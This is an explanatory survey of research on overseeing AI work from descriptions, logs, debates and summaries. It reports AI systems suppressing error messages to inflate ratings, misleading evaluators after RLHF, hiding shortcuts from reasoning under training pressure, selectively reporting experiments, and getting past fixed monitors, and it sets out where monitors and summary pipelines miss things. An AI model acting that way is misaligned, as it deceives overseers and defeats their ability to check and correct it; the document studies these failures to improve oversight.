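Papers can also leave out the experiments that went badly. Both systems can see the test results when they choose which experiment to develop or report, which inflates the reported performance. To measure this, the researchers took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, compared with none before the change.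 A paper about the chosen experiment can omit the other four, although the log records all five.

Luo and colleagues then had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four flaws. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The judge saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code:

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught | False alarms |
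|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Reporting misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

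With the paper alone, the judge did no better than chance overall. The logs and code helped with every flaw, most of all with data leakage, but the judge got both at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The study's design partly explains the improvement for data leakage. Leakage and misleading measures were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted them. To create leakage, they edited the code to include the test data in the training data, and changed the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, a judge with only the paper had nothing to find, while a judge with the logs could read about the flaw directly. Leakage that an agent caused by accident might be much less obvious in its log.

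Many false alarms also remained. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular flaw, a judge with logs and code, performing at its overall rates, would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 papers without the flaw. Only about 22% of its warnings would be right. Such a warning could help an overseer decide which projects to examine first, but it isn't enough to reject a paper.

Newer systems write more convincing papers, but that doesn't make the papers easier to check. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, point out that Luo and colleagues tested early systems without modern coding agents. Their own system uses one, and an AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for earlier systems. Yet they warn that fabricated descriptions are hard to detect and that such systems could learn to exploit reviewers' scores.

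### When the log contains the same error

Checking a report against its log works only if the log is right. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this with 74 small scientific programs. Each came with a log of its run, a file of results and a report that cited the source of every number. Dong made a faulty version of each set. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, results and log did not match. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number, which was either 1,000 times too large or 5% off.

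An automatic check that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 consistent errors. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each set four times and flagged 23 of the 25, for a sound reason in 21 cases. It usually worked out from the code what the answer should be. In one case, the code should have produced 1, but the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the programs also worked well, but it missed four faults that barely changed a number close to zero.

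An overseer needs to know who could have written or edited a log. A record made by software outside the agent's control is good evidence of what the agent did. A log file that the agent's own script produced is closer to another description by the agent, so rerunning the script is a better check.

The judge also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that were supposed to be sound. Dong read these warnings and found that 8 were correct, because the test materials contained unintended defects. Some of the false alarms in Luo and colleagues' audit could have the same explanation.

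Reading worked less well on data. Dong planted faults, such as swapped columns or mixed units, in 140 small tables of scientific measurements. A script based on each table's documentation flagged 92 of them, the judge flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The judge was good at catching implausible values. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms as impossible because their radii spanned a range of 135 picometres. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a bad table merge can cause. Finding duplicates means comparing many rows, which is easy for a script.

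Even when the judge could see the code, its verdict depended on how the agent's task was described. Dong had it review the same code for steps from larger scientific programs, first describing the whole problem as the task and then only the step. With the narrower description, the share of correct steps it flagged fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, because it had been flagging steps for not solving the whole problem. The share of defective steps it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

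Ordinary code was harder to judge. Dong collected 110 short functions that passed the tests visible to the model that wrote them but failed hidden ones. The judge had the code, the specification and the visible tests. It flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on a single reading and 30.0% over eight readings, along with 16.0% of correct ones. Running the hidden tests would have exposed all 110, but some of those tests required behaviour that the specification left open. Two AI raters thought this was true of 44 of the 57 functions that Dong's first three groups of judges all missed. For those functions, an overseer couldn't have learned what the user wanted from the code or the log.

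## What happens when models are trained on verdicts from descriptions?

A mistaken approval normally lets through one bad output. If developers also train the model on that verdict, the model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. A model trained on verdicts from descriptions therefore learns to produce work that sounds good when described, which it can do by avoiding defects or by keeping them out of the description.

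The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two, and no step in the process checks whether their verdicts are right. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these verdicts, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores.

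### Training on a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards when evaluators can't see everything an agent does. Their model has four steps:

1. The agent carries out a run, s. Its true value to the evaluator is G(s), called the *return*.
2. The evaluator sees only o(s), such as a log of the run.
3. The evaluator considers which runs could have produced that log and gives each one a probability, B(s′ | o).
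4. The evaluator rates the run by its expected return under those beliefs: G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen the whole run, so it trains the agent to maximize the average apparent return, G_obs, instead of the average true return, G.

In one example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run on the card. If the agent tries to install CUDA normally, the log records whether it succeeded. If the agent suppresses error messages, a success still appears in the log, but a failure doesn't. If the agent stops after installing the drivers, the log also shows nothing about CUDA.

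Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's return, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides it. An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. If the evaluator assigns probability h to a hidden failure, they rate the run at (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

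The table shows two cases. In case A, the installation works 50% of the time and h is 50%. In case B, it works 10% of the time and h is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, case A | Apparent return, case A | True return, case B | Apparent return, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Attempts CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

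In case A, the agent should attempt the installation normally. But the evaluator rates a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at −2, so training teaches the agent to suppress errors. Training favors suppression until h exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the trained agent switched to normal logging exactly at the predicted threshold.

In case B, the installation is so unlikely to work that the agent should stop. But the suspicious evaluator would take the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training with this evaluator stops the agent from hiding errors, while also teaching it to attempt a nearly hopeless installation just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

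### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them by comparing *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls below its true return. Each is zero otherwise.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return. In case A, suppressing errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.
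- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. In case B, attempting the installation cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but costs 3.5 in true return.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

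Their main theorem applies when the same run always produces the same observations. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and a truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The reason is that, for any policy:

apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

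A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals how much evaluators overestimate it minus how much they underestimate it. Compared with the policy that is actually best, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so this difference is larger. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. More overestimation with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

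Under the theorem, training on a partial view can still select the best policy, as it would in case A if h were above 83%. The theorem describes the policy RLHF would reach with unlimited feedback and perfect optimization, which real training only approximates.

This model also holds the evaluator's beliefs fixed. Someone who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would read every silent log as a failure, so suppressing errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average return correctly. Real evaluators can't know the exact policy, partly because training keeps changing it.

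### When the true reward can be recovered

Developers could instead account for the evaluator's partial view when they interpret the ratings. In the model, evaluators compare two logs and are more likely to choose the one with the higher expected return. With enough comparisons, developers can work out the difference in expected return between any two logs. If they also know the evaluator's beliefs, they can look for the true returns that would produce those differences.

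Let the matrix B contain the evaluator's beliefs, and let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards for individual states to give the return of a whole run. The feedback determines the true return function, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, exactly when:

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ is the set of return functions that an assignment of rewards could produce, and ker B is the set of changes to the returns that leave every log's expected return the same. The condition means that any possible change to the returns would alter the evaluator's rating of at least one log.

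The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learning system could give success with suppression a very high value and success without it a very low one, and still match every rating. It would then train the agent to suppress errors.

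A second example does meet the condition. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, the log shows nothing after a successful NumPy installation, but the agent can ask for a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues tested two cases, and ordinary RLHF went wrong in both. An evaluator who is 90% sure that no output means success trains the agent to skip NumPy, and one who is only 10% sure trains it to produce the long log. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in both cases.

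When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered returns. But developers would still need a good model of how evaluators interpret every log, and people don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. Developers can then recover the return of every run if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to approximate the features people have in mind, but their work is theoretical.

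### Why fewer reported defects can be bad news

The earlier example with 10,000 outputs shows what deceptive inflation would do to a description. In that example, 5% of outputs were defective, and the description mentioned 60% of the defects and raised a false alarm on 3% of sound outputs. Suppose the agent writes its own descriptions, and training on the overseer's verdicts cuts the share of defects it mentions to 10%:

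| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Defects mentioned | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| False alarms | 285 | 285 |
| Silent descriptions | 9,415 | 9,665 |
| Chance of a defect after a warning | 51% | 15% |
| Chance of a defect if the description is silent | 2.1% | 4.7% |

When a description mentions no defect, the chance that the output has one is now (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0450 / 0.9665, or about 4.7%. Such a description gives the overseer almost no reassurance, because the chance was 5% before they read it.

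The overseer sees warnings fall from 585 to 335, which would also happen if the agent's work had improved. If they still trust the old error rates, they will expect about 200 defects among the outputs they approve, but there will be 450.

### Evidence from training experiments

In 2017, OpenAI researchers reported the oldest case, a simulated robot hand that learned to move into its evaluators' line of sight. Lang and colleagues explain that a real grasp and a hand in front of the ball looked nearly the same, and the evaluators sometimes believed they were seeing a grasp. Lang and Forré point out that the approval still contained useful information. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as approval of grasping, which the evaluators did want.

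Models can also learn to make text more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the second, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose:

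| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Rise in approval of wrong outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

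In the first experiment, the evaluators did worse than chance after the training. The models had learned to quote selectively or invent quotations, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues did not design the rewards to encourage this. The programming reward was an automatic substitute for human verdicts, but it resembled them because evaluators tended to check programs with two or three simple tests.

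These evaluators had the output itself, along with the passage or the means to run the program, so they were not judging from descriptions alone. The arguments come closest to descriptions, because they were about a passage the evaluators had no time to read in full.

A model trained on a partial view may also break rules openly. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a search task with a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Before training, the models used the tool in less than 1% of cases. After training that rewarded only the final answer, they used it in more than 99% of cases, but passed off the result as an ordinary web search in only 5% to 15%. Since the reward didn't depend on how they found the answer, hiding the tool use would have gained them little.

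Li and colleagues' results on deception are mixed, although they say that this kind of training drove it to nearly 100% on all their tasks. In a role-playing test, in which agents could admit or conceal mistakes and bad motives, the deception rate rose for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69.0% to 30.9%.

The paper also tested monitors that read the whole run. With a fixed monitor, forbidden tool use stayed near 100% for two of the models and was 37% for the third. With a monitor trained alongside the agent, it fell to almost zero for all three. A fixed monitor can therefore fail even when it reads the whole run, if the agent learns to get past it.

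The most direct evidence that training can suppress disclosure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

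If the signs of shortcuts track their actual number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden, mentions stayed about constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The first run was small and not part of any production model.

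Even without such pressure, models' disclosure can lag behind their behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning made models use hints more often without a matching increase in how often they mentioned the hints.

### If someone else writes the description

None of these experiments trained a model on verdicts based on an independent describer's summaries. Wen and colleagues' models wrote the arguments that misled evaluators, and the model in Google's run wrote the reasoning that the training changed. The results therefore don't show that an independent describer would start to hide defects. If the verdicts don't affect the describer's own training, they don't reward it for hiding defects.

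Lang and colleagues' theorem still applies, as long as the describer always writes the same text about the same run. It fits this case better than one where the agent reports on itself, because their model leaves out agents that tell the evaluator what happened. The robot hand is the closest experimental parallel. It learned to look good from the camera's position, even though the camera wasn't biased toward any verdict. A describer that could examine the scene from several angles would be harder to exploit, but these experiments don't measure how much harder.

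Training can also make an independent describer less useful without changing how it works. In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 defective charts had only cosmetic faults, the other 200 had wrong data, and the describer mentioned every cosmetic fault but no data errors. Training on its descriptions could teach the agent to stop making cosmetic faults, which would be an improvement. But the 200 charts with wrong data would remain, and the describer's detection rate would fall from 60% to zero. The overseer would discover this only by opening charts whose descriptions mentioned no defect.

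## Can debate make up for not seeing the artifact?

An overseer who can't open an artifact can still question AI models that have seen it. If two models argue opposite sides, each has a reason to expose the other's false claims and omissions. In experiments, debate helped judges a great deal when they could also check short excerpts from the artifact. It is less reliable when judges see only the debaters' arguments, and it fails when both debaters miss the same flaw.

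### How debate and consultancy work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner. Only one agent can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A short debate can settle a question about a very long artifact because the agents only have to examine the point they disagree on. Suppose an agent says that 37 of the 1,024 commands in its log failed, and its opponent disputes the number. The agent states how many failed in each half of the log, and the opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single command. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then open one log entry. Irving and colleagues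 use the same method to count prime numbers. They also prove that, if standard beliefs in complexity theory are right, debate with perfect play lets a judge with limited computing power settle far harder problems than the judge could by checking one agent's answer directly.

But the judge has to be able to open that last entry. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

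Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. In most experiments the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. A manager who has only an agent's account of its work is in much the same position as this judge.

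### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them.

With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the debater arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could pick the most promising of the nine false digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

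The liar had to name its digit at the start. When it didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A vague description gives its writer similar freedom, because the writer can reinterpret it to fit whatever the overseer finds.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

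### Debates about a hidden story

Later experiments used language models and text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters had the story and could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Accuracy was:

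| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate from earlier research) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate helped mainly by bringing out omitted evidence. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancy cases, the consultant had held back key evidence and the judge had failed to draw it out with questions. The judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding something. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but only if it finds it. Poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates.

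The researchers also varied what GPT-4 Turbo saw as a judge. It was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate when the arguments came with checked quotations, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. However, people find quotations harder to follow without the arguments.

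The quotations were still no substitute for the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using three sets of questions about hidden articles. Debate beat consultancy, and for all but the weakest judge it also beat answering without the article. But every judge did best when it read the article itself.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed, which was right 88% of the time on these questions. Judges were then more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate, because believing a consultant who is usually right is a good strategy. However, judges were just as convinced when the consultant was wrong. With debate, they caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Whether an overseer should prefer debate depends on how often the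 agent is wrong and how harmful a missed error would be.

Debate may also be safer than consultancy as a source of training signals. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. But most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants' arguments side by side, so hearing both sides mattered more than the rebuttals.

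### Debates about a hidden image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate with a judge that could not see images. The debaters were four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each, and the judge was a text-only model with 32 billion. The questions came from three tests covering visual perception, mathematics and college subjects.

The researchers first found the questions on which a pair of models gave different answers. Each model then defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge read the arguments along with each debater's description of the image, and rated the arguments on whether they were relevant, plausible and consistent with that debater's description. It had no checked excerpts. In consultancy, one model defended its answer to the same judge. On the disputed questions, accuracy was:

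| Model | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Much of Molmo-O's 28.6-point gain probably comes from the judge siding with a better opponent. Qwen2.5-VL is a fairer test because it was the strongest model overall. An overseer who always trusted it would have been right on 55.0% of its disputed questions. Debate raised that by 5.5 points, only 0.6 more than consultancy did. When one debater was much better than the other, judging could make the answers worse.

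Still, a judge that never saw the images got some useful information from the arguments. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the judge's written reasoning. One model's average accuracy on the three tests rose from 45.3% to 52.1%, and the other's rose from 63.2% to 67.5%. Training on verdicts reached without the artifact can therefore improve a model, at least when the debating models are not trained to win.

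The judge's consistency check would miss the error if a debater described a blue car as red and then argued from that description. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by inventing details, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

### When both debaters make the same mistake

Adhikari and Lapata held debates only when two models disagreed. If both models gave the same wrong answer, there was no debate and the judge had no chance to correct the error.

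Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened on MME, a test with yes-or-no questions. If two models have accuracies *a* and *b* and disagree on a share *d* of the questions, the share that both get wrong is:

both wrong = 1 − (a + b + d) / 2

The four models' accuracies average 75.2%. The six pairs held 4,058 debates on 2,374 questions, so an average pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions. Together, these rates imply that an average pair shared a wrong answer on roughly 11%, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. Even a perfect judge could not have corrected these shared errors, because the pairs debated only when they disagreed.

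Using better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors. Similar errors also limit what blind users can learn by comparing several descriptions of one image.

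*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) asks both models about a claim and its logical opposite, which can expose some shared errors. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But this test would miss a shared error if both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

The experiments with hidden stories avoided shared errors by always assigning one debater to defend the right answer, even if neither model would have chosen it. Real overseers can't arrange this, because they don't know the right answer. They could order a critic to attack every output, but a critic that hasn't noticed the missing August bar in a sales chart would attack something else.

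### Genuine citations that mislead

Checking that a quotation is genuine doesn't show that it supports the debater's conclusion. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with ScamCourt, a system that decides whether online videos are scams. One model argues that the video is a scam and another that it isn't, and both cite the video's text and frames. Before the judge rules, a program checks that each quotation appears in the named source and that each cited frame exists, but it doesn't check what the frame shows. Unlike the judges in the earlier experiments, this judge also sees the video's text and twelve of its frames.

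One video was titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?", which the defence quoted as evidence that the video was an investigation. The prosecution then quoted the description, which invited viewers to join through the creator's link. Both quotations were genuine, and the judge correctly ruled that the video was a scam.

To measure how often such selective evidence works, the researchers gave judges arguments for the wrong verdict that cited only genuine material. The table shows how many initially correct verdicts became wrong:

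| Judge | Misleading argument only | Arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V, without extra training | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on videos without debates | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, ScamCourt training | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without extra training | 0.8% | 1.6% |

An opponent protected the weaker judges from most misleading arguments, but Claude Opus 5.5 was rarely misled even without one. Access to the debate barely changed ScamCourt's overall accuracy (93.4% with it, 93.3% without), but it reduced false alarms on harmless videos that resembled scams from 6.1% to 4.4%.

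One-sided arguments can also sway judges who can see the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges on answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but 29.7% of the same answers presented with a plausible one. They also rejected fewer correct answers when explanations were included, so the explanations mainly made them more likely to approve answers in general.

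### Whether the judge checks the critic

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can tell when the critic is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic problems where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model defended its answer, and a critic could agree or disagree.

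The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five model combinations and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so an overseer could save money by skipping the rebuttals.

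A judge without the artifact can't test an objection in this way unless someone supplies the relevant part. Otherwise, it has to decide which debater sounds more credible, and the results for this are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known technologies, and the debaters had no hidden source text to quote. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. But random guessing would have scored 50%, and about half of the judges had started with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

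### Details that nobody can quote

Checked excerpts work best when a small piece of the artifact settles the dispute. A line from a log can prove that a test failed, and a crop of a chart's axis can prove that August is missing. But no single excerpt shows that a page looks cluttered or that a story implies something it never states. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts.

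A critic also can't easily quote something that isn't there, such as tests that an agent never ran. The critic can instead challenge the agent to quote the line where the tests ran, and the judge can treat a failure to do so as an admission that they didn't run. Irving and colleagues describe a similar tactic in a game about a hidden photo of a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. If one claimed that a certain pixel was green and the other didn't reveal it, the judge could take the claim as true. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they did not test it formally.

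With images, the judge has to see the excerpt itself, because a debater could cite a real frame and misdescribe it, and a text-only judge would not know. A tool that returned the frame, or a crop of it, would let the judge settle the point by looking at a small part of the artifact.

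## When should an oversight pipeline open the artifact?

Overseers should open an output when the expected harm of missing a defect outweighs the effort of looking. They should also open a random sample of the outputs whose descriptions raise no concern, because otherwise they can't tell how much the descriptions leave out. Several real oversight systems put one or more layers of AI-written summaries between the output and the overseer, and few of their checks would have revealed what those summaries missed.

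### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which were far too long for the model to read at once. The method has four steps:

1. A program splits the book into about 200 passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. It joins 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarizes them together.
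4. It repeats this until a single summary covers the book, usually after four rounds of summarizing in total.

People trained the model by comparing its summaries. They judged each summary only against its direct input, which after the first round was other summaries. This saved a lot of time, since reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average. But someone who sees only the earlier summaries can't notice what those summaries left out.

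Suppose each round keeps 90% of the important facts it receives. Three rounds then keep 0.9³, or about 73%, and four keep about 66%. A rater who checked any one round against its input would still measure 90%.

The loss can be worse for information spread across a book. Wu and colleagues point out that small hints of love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme. False claims can also enter the lowest-level summaries and carry into the higher ones. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal.

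The researchers measured the total loss by having two people read each of 40 new books in full and rate the summaries. The book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single step. Only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency. Raters who had seen only the model's intermediate summaries might not have known that anything was missing.

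### Summaries of conversations and computer use

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading conversations one at a time. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but because of the summaries, staff investigated the accounts before taking any action and found coordinated abuse.

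Staff also compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

In a larger test, Clio sorted 19,476 model-written conversations into 20 topics with 94% accuracy. But each conversation was written around a single topic, so the test couldn't reveal the failure that staff had found by hand. The sample of 200 was also likely to miss rare failures, since a problem that affects one summary in 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

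A second Anthropic system monitors Claude when it operates a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and an overseer can't tell which from one click.

The system therefore works in two layers. A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then combines many summaries, usually from one user, into a report that rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions. People review the reports the system rates most concerning. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover them.

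Staff checked the first layer against the original interactions and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. With 2% falling short on completeness, a report on 100 interactions would draw on an average of two summaries too incomplete to judge harm.

The check on the second layer was weaker. A reviewer read the report first, and read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the report indicated a violation. This can expose false alarms but not violations that the report left out, because a reviewer who saw no violation in the report would have stopped there. Reviewing a random sample of interactions from users with harmless-looking reports would have tested for such omissions, although Sumers and colleagues note that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns.

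### Reading agents' logs

Some tools judge AI agents without reading the log. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a system in which a script reduces each coding session to a short list of facts, including the first 200 characters of the user's request, the number of errors, the types of file the agent touched, and whether it ran any tests. A small judge model answers questions about the session from this list.

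The developers trained the small judge on verdicts from a stronger model that had read the same list. If the two agree, the small judge has learned to imitate the stronger one, but their agreement can't show whether the list omits something important, such as what the tests covered.

A better check is to have people read the logs in full. *Catching One in Five* (2026) did this for an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in AI judge had caught well under a quarter of the recurring problems that people confirmed. The judge did worse on problems that spanned more turns of the conversation.

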